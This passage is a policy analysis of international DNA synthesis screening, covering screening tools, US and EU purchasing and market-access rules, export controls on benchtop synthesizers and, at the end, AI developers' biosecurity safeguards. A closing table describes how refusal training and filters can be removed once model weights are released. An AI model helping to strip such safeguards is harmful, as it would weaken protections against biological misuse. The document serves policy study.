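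The Common Mechanism was a response to this problem. A working group organized by NTI and the World Economic Forum proposed it in 2020, and experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America guided its design. IBBIS, the foundation that took it over in 2024, is based in Switzerland partly so that the tool doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system. Anyone can inspect the code, and a provider can run it on its own computers without sending orders to anyone else.

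Reaching international agreement meant limiting the Common Mechanism's baseline to sequences with well-established links to disease or toxicity, from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that these are only a fraction of the sequences that someone could misuse. Companies can add their own databases, but the companies that most need a free tool are the least likely to have a database to add.

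SecureDNA, another free system with a base in Switzerland, handles confidentiality differently, using a method designed to keep the customer's sequence private while it checks the order against a database of hazards. The checks are automatic and cover orders as short as 30 letters of DNA. Its developers have tried it on 67 million letters from providers in the United States, Europe and China. Chinese and Western companies can evidently use the same tool, even when their governments share little information.

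Free tools remove much of the cost of finding a dangerous sequence, but someone still has to pay the specialists who review flagged orders. Even a fully automatic system needs a way for a legitimate vaccine researcher to get a flagged order approved.

ISO 20688-2, the international screening standard, is more useful to governments that hesitate. Zakaria and colleagues call it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening orders. A small country could refer to it in a law or purchasing rule instead of writing its own requirements. Providers would also benefit if several countries accepted the same certificate. But a certificate means little unless someone competent tests the company, and countries would still need to find or train people to do that.

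A common definition of sequences of concern would help with cost, capacity and political hesitation. Providers would know what they had to flag, small regulators would not need to write a list, and governments would worry less about conflicting rules. IBBIS and the independent working group that began inside the IGSC are trying to bring definitions closer, but participation is voluntary. The group faces the same trade-off as the Common Mechanism's designers, which is that a list is likely to get shorter as more countries have to agree on it.

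### Starting with a low step

Guidance in the richest countries increasingly covers AI-designed sequences and advanced testing. Zakaria and colleagues worry that providers with no screening will see these as entry requirements and give up. They call this "policy leapfrogging" and propose that countries adopt screening in steps. The table summarizes the steps they list.

| Stage | What changes | Sign of progress |
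|---|---|---|
| Entry | Providers compare orders with a recognised list, check each customer's email, affiliation and address, keep records and name someone to handle suspicious orders | Staff report concerns instead of quietly refusing or filling the order |
| Stronger checks | Providers consider what a sequence does and verify licences or approvals for riskier orders | Fewer unexplained high-risk orders from customers nobody can verify |
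| Shared testing | Providers join benchmarking exercises, share anonymised data and update their tools for AI-designed sequences | Detection improves over time |
| Enforcement | Governments attach conditions to public money or impose legal duties, with proportionate penalties | Small providers stay in the regulated market |

Governments would also provide templates, affordable tools and pilot projects, so a company could take the first step without hiring a biosecurity expert. Starting with basic screening makes the most sense where the alternative is no screening at all, since even a basic check stops some careless orders. Still, Zakaria and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework in practice.

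The first step risks becoming permanent. Companies build their systems around the first rule, and a government that has announced a policy feels less pressure to improve it. The 200-letter threshold in the 2010 US guidance lasted more than a decade, although Epstein and colleagues report that commenters broadly agreed it should fall to 40 or 50 letters.

Europe has a similar precedent in the voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research that the European Commission recommended in 2008. RAND found that the code had broad political support and influenced some national policies, but no member state made it binding law. If DNA screening also remained voluntary, RAND's model suggests that the EU would stop about 1 percent of attacks, compared with the 35 percent it could stop with a mandate.

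American screening policy took 16 years to move from voluntary guidance to a funding condition and then to outside testing, which is still not fully in force. A first step can lead to stronger rules, but AI is changing biology too quickly for other countries to take that long.

A government with the power to bind all its providers would probably do better to start by requiring a simple check than by issuing sophisticated voluntary guidance. A simple check that every provider must carry out leaves fewer gaps than guidance that most of them ignore, and officials can improve the software and the list later. A voluntary policy may never reach the companies that have decided not to screen.

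A country could also put the date of the next step into its first law. California has done this with its threshold, which falls to 50 letters in October 2027 without another vote. A promise to review the rule is weaker, because the review can end with no change. But a fixed date is risky for a country that is still waiting for tools and trained staff. If they don't arrive in time, small providers may ignore the stricter rule or close. Making the date depend on when the tools and staff arrive could instead leave the country on the first step indefinitely.

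## How the rules of large markets bind foreign providers

A provider may start screening because of a rule in a country where it has no office. If its customers there can buy only from companies that screen, it has to screen or lose those sales. Governments can create this pressure in two ways. A market-access rule puts a duty on every company that sells to buyers in the country, as the Senate bill S. 3741 would. A purchasing rule restricts the buyers, as the United States does when it tells federally funded laboratories which companies they may use. Neither requires the government to inspect a laboratory abroad or persuade a foreign parliament to act.

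### What the foreign provider stands to lose

Suppose a German provider sells DNA to an American university that has federal grants. Once NSTM-6 is fully in force, the university's purchasing office will check whether the company is on the government's list and buy elsewhere if it isn't. The company has to weigh its American sales against the cost of qualifying. To qualify, it must connect its ordering system to a verified Screener, find someone to review flagged orders, and apply. It then chooses whether to run the same checks on customers in Berlin and São Paulo, whom the American rule doesn't cover.

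According to IFP, a provider in Germany has already adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. Eurofins Genomics, part of a Luxembourg-based group, has also attested to the 2024 framework in its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, although it has a laboratory in Kentucky and so isn't purely foreign.

Whether qualifying pays depends mostly on how much a provider sells to covered buyers. Consider a hypothetical provider with $5 million in annual revenue and a 20 percent profit margin. If 35 percent of its sales go to covered buyers, it would lose $350,000 a year in profit by refusing to screen. If only 2 percent do, it would lose $20,000. If compliance costs $50,000 a year, the provider would screen in the first case and give up its American customers in the second. The last column shows the results if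 compliance costs only $10,000.

| Share of sales covered | Profit at stake | Gain from complying at a cost of $50,000 | Gain at a cost of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | −$30,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| 35% | $350,000 | $300,000 | $340,000 |

At the lower cost, even the provider with 2 percent of its sales at stake would comply. Free software and ready-made instructions therefore bring more providers into compliance with a foreign rule, as well as saving them money. *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave providers a six-step guide to the 2024 framework, a sample attestation form and a list of screening tools. Some screening companies also sell what AEI calls "compliance in a box", which screens both sequences and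 customers.

The calculation overstates what a provider loses by leaving the market if it can sell the same capacity to someone else. A company ten times as large, with the same 2 percent of its sales covered by the rule, would have $200,000 at stake and would probably comply, because much of the cost of a screening system doesn't grow with sales. So the providers that a foreign rule fails to bind are likely to be small.

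Several markets can also influence a provider together if they accept the same certificate. Suppose the same provider makes 3 percent of its sales to covered buyers in the United States and another 3 percent in Europe. If each market had its own standard and each cost $50,000 to meet, the provider would ignore both, since each market is worth only $30,000. If one certificate satisfied both, the provider would have $60,000 in sales at stake and a reason to screen. Mehta and Hopkins expect American purchasing rules to push companies towards the ISO standard for this reason.

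### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Anu Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) describes the same process in other industries, where EU rules on chemicals, food and privacy changed what companies did around the world without any treaty. She calls this the "Brussels effect". Earlier scholars described a "California effect", in which companies that met California's strict rules often found it easiest to apply them to everything they made.

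Bradford distinguishes two stages. Exporters first follow the foreign rule because they want the sales. Some then lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that competitors who sell only at home bear the same cost. The German provider in IFP's account has reached the first stage and would now have a commercial reason to support the EU's proposed mandate.

In Bradford's view, this happens only if a government has a big market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. The target of the rule must also be unable to move to another jurisdiction, and companies must find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to keep a laxer one for other customers.

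Synthetic DNA meets the first condition for some providers but not others. The United States is the largest buyer, which gives it leverage over companies that sell worldwide. But Bradford measures a market's power over each exporter by how much the exporter sells there compared with elsewhere. EU rules on recycling old cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost none. US rules would likewise have little effect on a foreign DNA provider that serves hospitals and universities in its own region.

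American officials can't easily inspect a foreign provider's premises, and they might struggle to collect a fine if it has no American assets. However, NIST can send test orders to a provider anywhere, and the health department can take it off the list. Bradford considers the power to exclude companies essential, and the United States has it if the agencies have enough money to find out which companies to exclude.

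Bradford wrote that Europe had generally been the stricter regulator of consumer and environmental risks since the 1980s, but with screening the roles are partly reversed, because the United States was first to make it a condition of research funding. If the EU adopts its Biotech Act, neither set of rules will be stricter on every point. A company that sells in both markets would have to keep records for eight years under the American rules and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours under the European ones. Bradford anticipates this outcome, in which companies must follow a combination of rules that is stricter than any one government's.

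DNA screening fits the condition about moving away worst. European consumers stay in Europe, so a company can't avoid EU product rules by moving its factory. A university that depends on federal grants can't move away either. But the person screening is meant to stop can order from anywhere, and an outbreak can cross the border later. A European ban on an unsafe toy makes European children safer even if the manufacturer goes on selling it elsewhere. But a rule that makes every provider with American customers screen those customers' orders would still leave Americans exposed to a virus that someone built with DNA bought and delivered abroad.

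For that reason, it matters a great deal whether providers extend their checks to all customers.

### One standard or two

In Bradford's clearest examples of rules spreading abroad, companies couldn't cheaply follow two standards. Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with EU chemical rules, wherever it sold the product. American farmers who grew both genetically modified and unmodified crops had to keep them apart from planting to shipping, so some grew only varieties that the EU had approved. By contrast, film distributors easily sell DVDs with different regional codes, and a multinational employer can give its workers different holidays in each country, so a strict rule in one market doesn't change what they do in others.

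DNA synthesis looks more like the DVDs, because a provider makes each order separately for a named customer. It could add a question about federal funding to its order form, screen the covered orders and ship the rest unchecked. This would need no second production line and little new software.

The saving from doing so would also be small for many companies. Suppose the provider with 35 percent of its sales covered fills 10,000 other orders a year, which bring in about $650,000 in profit. RAND's assumptions about flagged orders imply a review cost of €0.50 to €4 per order, or €5,000 to €40,000 a year. Saving €5,000 would hardly justify maintaining two procedures, but saving €40,000 might well do so for a company that competes on price.

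Customer checks are getting cheaper, which strengthens the case for screening everyone. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. For 1,000 customers not covered by the American rule, the bill would fall from about $14,000 to about $1,200. But checks would still delay orders, and some private customers may leave if the provider starts asking what they plan to do with an order. The provider would probably worry more about losing them than about the price of the check.

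Universities, however, may prefer companies that screen every order. A scientist may have both federal and private grants, or not know which account will pay, and if a provider sends an unscreened order to a federally funded laboratory, the whole university could lose its funding. Kevin Esvelt hopes that providers will apply the new policy to all their customers. That is reasonable to expect of companies that sell mainly to universities, but less so of those with a few academic customers and a large private business.

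The government could certify the whole company instead of the individual sale, on the condition that it screen every order, domestic or foreign. A provider that kept a laxer standard for some customers would then lose its place on the American list. Bradford calls this kind of constraint legal non-divisibility. In her example, the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, and the two American companies couldn't merge everywhere except Europe.

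It is unclear how far NSTM-6 does this. NTI writes that a company must screen "every order" of 50 letters or more to qualify, which suggests a company-wide duty. But it also writes that nothing requires companies with both federally funded and private customers to screen everyone. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "every order" means every covered order. Whether the duty is company-wide could matter more for customers outside the United States than anything else in the policy. Even a company-wide duty would have a gap if a corporate group could certify one subsidiary and serve other customers through another.

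### From a third of purchases to half of orders

Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, depending on the products counted, and that North America as a whole makes 40 to 55 percent. They argue that American rules could reach beyond the domestic market, "plausibly mitigating risk from roughly half of global orders".

The first estimate comes from a market-research firm's report on oligonucleotides, which are short pieces of DNA or RNA, so it may not hold for gene-length orders. AEI puts the United States' share of the world market at 55 percent, but the market report it links to gives 54.61 percent for all of North America. All these figures measure shares of spending, which can differ from shares of orders.

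To bring the total to half, American rules must also lead companies to check about 17 percent of foreign customers' orders if the US share is 40 percent, or about 29 percent if it is 30 percent. This is possible if large international companies screen all their customers, and it is more plausible because, as AEI observes, about four companies control much of the bulk market. But it depends on whether companies apply one standard to all customers or separate standards to US and foreign customers, which Mehta and Hopkins do not measure.

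For the "half," they cite a note from Rocco Casagrande, who estimates that about 75 percent of American life-science research is federally funded. If 75 percent of American purchases were also federally funded, a funding condition would directly cover that share of the US market, or 22.5 to 30 percent of world purchases, which lowers the starting point. Reaching half would then require checks on 29 to 35 percent of all other orders, including those from privately funded American buyers. Mehta and Hopkins list pharmaceutical companies and contract manufacturers among the main purchasers, and much of these companies' spending is private, so the starting point could be even lower.

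Half of global orders is a reasonable guess at how far American rules might extend if large providers apply them to everyone, but it is a poor estimate of how much risk the rules would remove, because many of those orders are probably screened already. If the estimate that 20 percent of orders go unscreened is right, and the unscreened orders are spread evenly across the market, rules with that reach would add checks to about 10 percent of all orders. The number would probably be smaller, because companies with many American customers are more likely to screen already. The rules could still improve existing checks through testing.

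### What Chinese membership shows

Chinese companies are an especially useful test of these rules because no known national policy in China requires them to screen. In April 2017 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2017) announced that the gene synthesis company of China's BGI had joined, along with Bioneer (Korea's leading provider) and a synthesis centre at the University of Edinburgh. Mehta and Hopkins take Chinese companies' participation as a sign that industry requirements can produce agreement where the two governments share little information.

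BGI's case is good evidence that a Chinese provider can adopt a standard developed largely by Western companies and stay in business. But the American purchasing rule can't have caused the adoption, because it began in April 2025, eight years after the announcement about BGI. American customers may have had some influence before then, because US guidance had recommended screening since 2010. A wish to look trustworthy abroad would also explain the adoption.

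Membership in the consortium is also limited evidence of good screening. According to EBRC, companies had to demonstrate their screening to join, but as of 2022 nobody required another test later.

The number of Chinese companies that accepted the rule's terms is a better measure of its influence. By January 2026, nine months after the requirement took effect, AEI had found only one attestation, which suggests that the rule had little influence in China. But the framework was a weak test, because companies already knew that the government planned to replace it. NSTM-6 should be a better test once the government publishes its list.

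The number may be low partly because of who the customers are. Researchers told AEI that the American biotechnology industry increasingly outsources cheap, bulk gene synthesis to China. Many of those buyers are private companies, which the funding condition doesn't cover. S. 3741 would cover them, putting much more of a Chinese provider's American revenue at stake. In the earlier example, a company could move from the 2 percent row of the table to the 35 percent row.

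### Grants that cross borders

The purchasing condition can also apply abroad, because NSTM-6 covers subrecipients. A laboratory in Kenya or Brazil that receives part of an American university's grant would presumably have to use listed companies too. Its usual provider might then have to qualify for the list, even if it has never sold anything to the United States.

Gigi Gronvall objects in 王's article that the policy applies only within the United States. That is true for foreign providers and their customers who don't receive U.S. funding. But a foreign laboratory that accepts U.S. funding also accepts its terms, unless the agencies exempt it.

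A small American grant could affect all of a foreign university's purchases of synthetic DNA. Suppose the university spends $1 million a year on synthetic DNA, of which $20,000 comes from the grant. If the purchasing office checks how each order is funded, the grant's condition affects $20,000 in sales. If the office decides that separating the accounts is too risky and tells every laboratory to use the American list, the condition affects the full $1 million. The university could also turn down the grant as not worth the trouble.

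This leverage grows with the amount of research that American agencies fund in a country, so it is weakest in the countries they avoid. The May 2025 executive order that led to NSTM-6 also required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful) in countries of concern such as China. There may be good reasons to stop this funding, but doing so also means the government can't use those grants to set purchasing conditions.

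People in other countries have no vote on these conditions. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) endorses the criticism that the EU spreads its rules through market access without giving the people affected a democratic say or considering local circumstances. Bradford responds to similar criticism by arguing that companies adjust to EU rules because they want to sell there, and that the EU is mainly regulating its own market.

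In the DNA market, unfair burdens are more likely to fall on scientists than on providers. If a German company applies American checks to all its customers, a Kenyan researcher may have to satisfy a reviewer who has never heard of her institute, under a standard her government had no part in writing. This is a reason to let foreign institutions prove their legitimacy in ways that suit them, but not a strong reason to leave their orders unchecked, since a provider that screens badly endangers Kenyans too.

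### Providers outside the market

NTI points out that companies with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of the new policy. A company with only local customers in a country without a mandate has even less reason, since S. 3741 wouldn't affect it either. A strategic buyer would look for these providers, and their conduct wouldn't change just because competitors chose to qualify for the American market.

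Qualifying is also voluntary for a foreign company that has American customers. AEI expects a mandate either to move American business away from Chinese companies or to make those companies prove that they meet US standards. American buyers would get screened DNA either way, but a company that gave up the American market could keep selling unscreened DNA everywhere else. It might also compete harder for customers there to replace its lost sales.

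### When rivalry closes the market

A market-access rule works by letting a company sell only if it screens. If the government excludes the company for other reasons, the rule no longer gives it an incentive to screen.

On October 28, 2026, the Trump administration announced that it would block shipments from BGI Group and its affiliates, alleging ties to forced labour in Xinjiang. BGI denied the allegation, according to ABC News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026). The announcement came 20 days after Mehta and Hopkins published their article, which uses BGI as an example of cooperation on screening. If the ban covers BGI's synthetic DNA, as its wording suggests, BGI can't win back American customers by screening better, and the United States can no longer use access to its market to influence one of China's largest providers. BGI may still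 screen orders to satisfy buyers elsewhere.

Purchasing rules can serve the same rivalry. A statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3334e–1* gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days from December 18, 2025 to set a policy that keeps intelligence agencies from contracting with certain Chinese biotechnology companies for products made with synthetic DNA or RNA. Congress also asked in late 2025 for a list of "biotechnology companies of concern". Intelligence agencies have obvious reasons not to show their orders to a foreign rival, but a Chinese provider that expects to end up on such a list has little reason to spend money on American certification.

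China has been reducing its dependence on foreign companies too. CSET's *China Technology and BGI* describes 2021 guidance for public buyers to favour local versions of 315 products, including DNA sequencers and other laboratory instruments. MGI Tech, a BGI affiliate, called this "trend of domestic substitution" an opportunity. The guidance concerns equipment more than DNA orders, but a similar preference for local DNA would give Chinese providers a larger protected market at home and less need for customers abroad.

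The United States can exclude particular companies for security or human rights reasons and still offer others market access in return for screening. To keep that offer credible, it would have to tell foreign providers which conduct leads to exclusion and accept the providers that pass its tests. The more Chinese companies it shuts out regardless of how they screen, the more their screening will depend on Chinese law and on customers in other countries.

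## Export controls and synthesis machines sold abroad

The threat of losing customers can push a provider to screen, but it does little once a laboratory can make its own DNA on a benchtop synthesizer. No provider sees those sequences, so any safeguard has to be built into the machine or made a condition of its sale.

Benchtop DNA synthesizers still make only short strands, according to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024). Chemical models, on sale since the 1980s, make strands of fewer than 50 letters. A newer model that uses enzymes cost $292,000 and reached 120 letters, which was too short to compete with providers that sell whole genes. Several companies were working on machines that could compete.

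### The Australia Group's lists

The first laws to apply to these machines were export controls, which require a manufacturer to get a licence from its own government before shipping certain goods abroad. Many governments coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment that someone could use in a weapons programme.

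Each member of the Australia Group writes the Group's control lists, which are not a treaty, into its own law, and its own officials decide each licence application. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Update to the Australia Group's Common Control List* explains that the Group expects members to refuse a licence when they are concerned that a listed item might end up in a chemical or biological weapons programme.

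The lists cover genetic material as well as whole organisms. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) explains that the controls include any gene specific to a listed virus. The Australia Group had also widened the text on viral genes, which once mentioned only the risk from the sequence itself, to include the RNA and proteins that cells make from it. A provider therefore has to check the sequence of a piece of DNA to know whether it needs a licence to ship it abroad. The 2024 US framework also relied on export controls. For foreign orders, its sequences of concern included those from agents on the Commerce Control List, the American list of goods subject to export control, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

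The Australia Group agreed to add synthesizers to its control list in February 2017, according to a US rule reposted in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of the February 2017 Australia Group (AG) Intersessional Decisions*. An earlier version of the entry covered automated machines designed to make continuous nucleic acids longer than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5 percent. The current version, in the Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), lowers the length threshold to 500 letters and removes the error-rate condition, so it covers more machines.

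The entry also covers software for these machines that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. It exempts software that is in the public domain or that anyone can buy and install without much help. An openly released AI design tool therefore falls outside the entry, even if a laboratory uses it with a listed machine.

Australia Group members turn these decisions into law at different speeds. The Group agreed on the software control in May 2021, and the US adopted it that October in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021). The Bureau's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) adopted decisions from the Group's 2023 meetings in December 2024. That month, Canada told exporters that a recent change to the synthesizer entry would appear in the next edition of its export guide. Until all members have adopted a change, a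 machine might need a licence in one member country but not in another.

### What a licence can and can't do

The 500-letter threshold is more than four times the length that the best enzymatic machine in IFP's survey could make. Neither that machine nor the chemical models with shorter limits would need a licence under this entry. Members also have "catch-all" rules for unlisted goods, but these apply when an exporter knows, or its government has warned it, that a buyer wants the goods for a weapon. A company selling to an ordinary-looking laboratory would have no such knowledge.

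A higher length threshold exempts machines that make only short strands, which are routine supplies for diagnostic tests. If every such machine needed a licence, officials would spend most of their time on harmless sales. But a fixed length applies equally to careful and reckless laboratories, and the Group has to keep changing it as the machines improve.

Officials decide on an export licence once, but the machine may run for years. They can ask who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to do, but they cannot know which sequences the buyer's staff will want later. Checking whether the machine might end up in a weapons programme is more likely to identify a suspicious government institute than one dangerous employee at a respectable university. Sales within a country need no export licence.

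Specialists disagree about how consistently governments apply export controls. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, written before NSTM-6, called them the only rules that governments consistently applied to these machines. IFP doubted that members followed the Group's guidelines consistently, since nobody can enforce them. Both could be right if governments have all adopted the same rule but their officials apply it differently.

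Suppose a questionable buyer approaches manufacturers in three member countries, and each country's officials have a 10 percent chance of approving the sale. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 27 percent. The Group tries to stop buyers from getting around a refusal in this way with a "no undercut" policy, under which a member must consult any other member that has already refused essentially the same export. The policy helps only if officials share their refusals and recognise the buyer.

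Countries outside the Group have no such obligation. China is not a member and decides for itself which machines need a licence. India is a member but has no known national policy on screening DNA orders, so a country can evidently control machines and pathogens at its border without any rule for the DNA its companies sell.

### Checking the buyer through a distributor

Manufacturers often sell abroad through local companies. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* reports one such agreement for a French company's machine. A local distributor may know better than the manufacturer whether a laboratory is genuine. But the distributor earns money from the sale, and the manufacturer may never speak to the final user.

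IFP cites a manufacturer that reviewed its own compliance in 2021 and found that distributors and resellers had sold some of its products into embargoed countries, possibly in violation of US law. The company reported this voluntarily, which means the export licensing system had not caught the sales. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the buyers misused the machines.

IFP proposes different levels of customer checks. Every buyer would have to prove their identity and pass a check against government watch lists, and anyone who planned to make sequences of concern would also need permission from a biosafety authority. Because the checks happen only once, they would add little to the price of a machine that costs as much as a house.

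The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) goes further than most rules on foreign buyers. It would let companies supply "biotechnology products of concern" to people outside the Union only if they had a legitimate need. However, the detailed steps for verifying that need apply to sales on the Union market. The checks would also cover a machine only if the act's annex included it.

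### Machines that need permission for each job

A trustworthy buyer can have an employee who misuses the machine, so both the US policy and the EU proposal also require screening in the machine itself. NSTM-6 requires a verified Screener to authorise each job. NTI considers this an advance on the 2024 framework, which dealt with the sale of machines. The EU proposal requires a mechanism that screens for the sequences of concern in the act's annex. It doesn't require an outside service to approve each job, but it forbids manufacturers to store the screening database on the machine unencrypted or in a form users could extract.

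| | Australia Group entry | NSTM-6 | Proposed EU Biotech Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Automated, over 500 letters | Those that recipients of federal life-science funding buy | All those made available in the EU |
| Main safeguard | Export licence | Verified Screener authorises each job | Built-in screening mechanism |
| Sales to other countries | Covered | Only if the buyer has US federal funding | No screening requirement for exported machines |
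| Machines already in use | Only if someone exports them | Not covered; trade-ins encouraged | No duty to add screening |

The American rule is stricter about how the machine works, but the EU proposal covers many more buyers. A private company in Boston could buy a machine without the American safeguard, whereas one in Munich would need a machine with some kind of screening. The EU proposal leaves the quality of that screening to later guidance and national inspectors. Inspectors could make test purchases, but this is much less practical for a $292,000 machine than for a piece of DNA, so they would probably have to test machines at the manufacturer.

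Manufacturers and customers have argued about whether a synthesis machine should need an internet connection. Some laboratories keep equipment offline to protect valuable designs, which a connected machine could expose to hackers. An offline machine, though, can refuse a job but can't alert anyone that the same user keeps trying to make something dangerous. Its list of dangerous sequences is also hard to keep current.

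SecureDNA, the free screening system, can already screen sequences centrally for benchtop machines that stay off the internet. The laboratory sends the sequence to a central service, which returns a digital certificate for that job. Staff then carry the certificate to the machine on a small hardware device. This arrangement may count as the limited offline use that NSTM-6 allows.

Central screening also makes updates much easier, because the service can add a new sequence of concern for every machine at once. If each machine holds its own encrypted list, the manufacturer has to deliver the update and the owner has to install it. The requirement in the EU article applies when companies make machines available. The article doesn't mention later updates, although the Commission could address them in guidance.

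Dependence on a central service is risky for foreign laboratories because the machine may stop working if the service closes or sanctions stop it from serving their country. A laboratory in Brazil might reasonably hesitate to spend its equipment budget on a machine that needs permission from an American or Swiss organisation for every job. Several approved services in different countries would reduce that risk, provided they all met the same standard.

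### Resale and old machines

NSTM-6 leaves out the machines that laboratories already own. Most of these make short strands, so the gap is less serious than it would be if gene-length machines were already common. But good laboratory equipment lasts a long time, and its owner may sell it, give it to another department or leave it behind when a company closes.

The Arms Control Association wants owners to tell a government agency about every sale or transfer of a synthesis machine, but acknowledges that checking compliance in other countries would be difficult. The US health department's 2023 guidance had already suggested that manufacturers track transfers voluntarily. A used machine above the threshold needs an export licence to cross a border, but the seller has to know this, and a university's surplus-equipment office might not.

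The text of S. 3741 on Congress Docket covers distributors and resellers who sell machines to people in the United States. That rule would be easier to apply to a specialist dealer than to a laboratory that sells one old machine online.

Manufacturers can also track some machines through chemical sales. Some machines run only on the manufacturer's own chemicals, so their owners have to keep buying from it. The 2023 guidance recommended checking the buyers of such chemicals, and IFP proposes tracing each shipment as the United States does with medicines. An order from an unknown laboratory would then show that a machine had a new owner. This would not work for machines that use common chemicals sold by many companies.

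Disposal has received less attention. Neither the Australia Group's entry nor the EU article on machines covers what an owner should do with a machine at the end of its life. The trade-ins and buy-backs that NSTM-6 encourages would take old machines out of circulation, but someone would have to fund them. Public money might be well spent on a few hundred machines that could make long sequences, but less so on old models that make only short strands.

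### A small number of manufacturers

Despite these gaps, governments have an advantage in regulating machines over DNA orders, because there are fewer suppliers. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, but in December 2024 IFP listed only four that had or were developing machines for that market. Three of the four were based in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all belong to the Australia Group. If those countries required their companies to build screening into every machine, including exports, buyers in countries with no screening law would get it too.

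Neither NSTM-6 nor the EU proposal does this. A manufacturer might still put screening in every machine, because designing and supporting two models costs money. That makes a common standard more likely for machines than for DNA orders. But much of the screening is software, and the manufacturer could leave it out of machines sold to countries that don't require it. Exporting governments could prevent that by making screening a condition of the export licence for machines that need one.

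This advantage may not last. IFP's list left out several manufacturers of short-strand machines, including Tsingke in China, because they had no plans to make much longer sequences. But these companies already know how to build and sell synthesizers, and they could change their plans. One forecaster IFP consulted wrote that the basic technology for machines that make longer strands already existed, and that none of the several competing methods was clearly ahead. New companies could therefore enter the market, including some outside the Australia Group.

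IFP worked with forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to estimate how quickly the market would develop.

| Forecast made in 2024 | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First machine to make 5,000 letters | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| First machine to make 10,000 letters | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Cheapest 5,000-letter machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
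| Machines sold that can make 1,000 letters | 92 | 17 to 297 |
| Machines sold that can make 5,000 letters | 54 | 11 to 172 |

If these sales forecasts are roughly right, a few licensing offices could track every gene-length machine in the world for the rest of the decade. The forecasters reasonably expected a small market, since DNA from providers is cheap and providers can use the same new technology in their own factories. But the forecasts are two years old, and AI design tools have improved a lot since 2024. IFP expected these tools to increase demand for synthesis because researchers can now design more proteins than they can easily test.

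Governments have little time to act. NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027, less than a year before the forecasters' median date for a 5,000-letter machine, and they gave about a one in four chance that such a machine would be on sale before September 2027. The EU may not have adopted its act by then. Any gene-length machine that a private laboratory buys before a rule covers it will join the machines that NSTM-6 does not cover, and it will be much more capable than the current ones.

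## Rules for AI models across borders

Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them to another country in minutes, which makes models harder to control than synthesizers, which customs officers can stop at a border, or DNA, which providers can refuse to ship. Several governments now regulate the companies that train the most capable models. Their laws mostly require a company to plan for dangerous uses and follow its plan. None of the main laws lists the biological requests that a model must refuse.

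### What developers do

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that large AI developers founded. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers people who have ordinary access to a model and misuse it to create a biological threat. Developers try to stop them in four main ways.

Developers can leave hazardous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes lists of dangerous biological topics that the group supplied for this purpose. Developers used the lists in designing several frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

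Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Both methods make mistakes. Most people who ask a model about biology are students or scientists, so a developer that blocks too much loses honest users, much as a provider does when its software flags too many orders. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark that scores models on whether they refuse dangerous requests and whether they still answer harmless ones.

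Vetted access makes the choice less stark because a developer can keep strict filters for the public and relax them for researchers who prove who they are and what they are working on.

These safeguards hold up very differently once a developer releases a model's weights (its parameters).

| Safeguard | What happens once anyone can download the model |
|---|---|
| Leaving out hazardous training data | The gap remains until someone trains the model on the missing material |
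| Training the model to refuse | Someone can train the refusals away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can run the model without them |
| Vetted access | Nobody needs the developer's permission any more |

Large developers rely most on the safeguards in the last two rows. According to the research group Epoch AI, 95 percent of frontier language models with biological safeguards use filters, and 62 percent restrict access.

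### The EU's duties and its 36 evaluators

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A code of practice from July 2025 details developers' duties under the EU AI Act and lists biological weapons among the risks to assess. Signing is voluntary, but Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that doesn't sign must meet the same duties some other way. The Act therefore requires a developer to reduce biological risk but lets it choose among filters, refusals, vetted access and data removal.

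The European Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year, until its powers began on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The powers also apply to companies outside the EU that supply the European market, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

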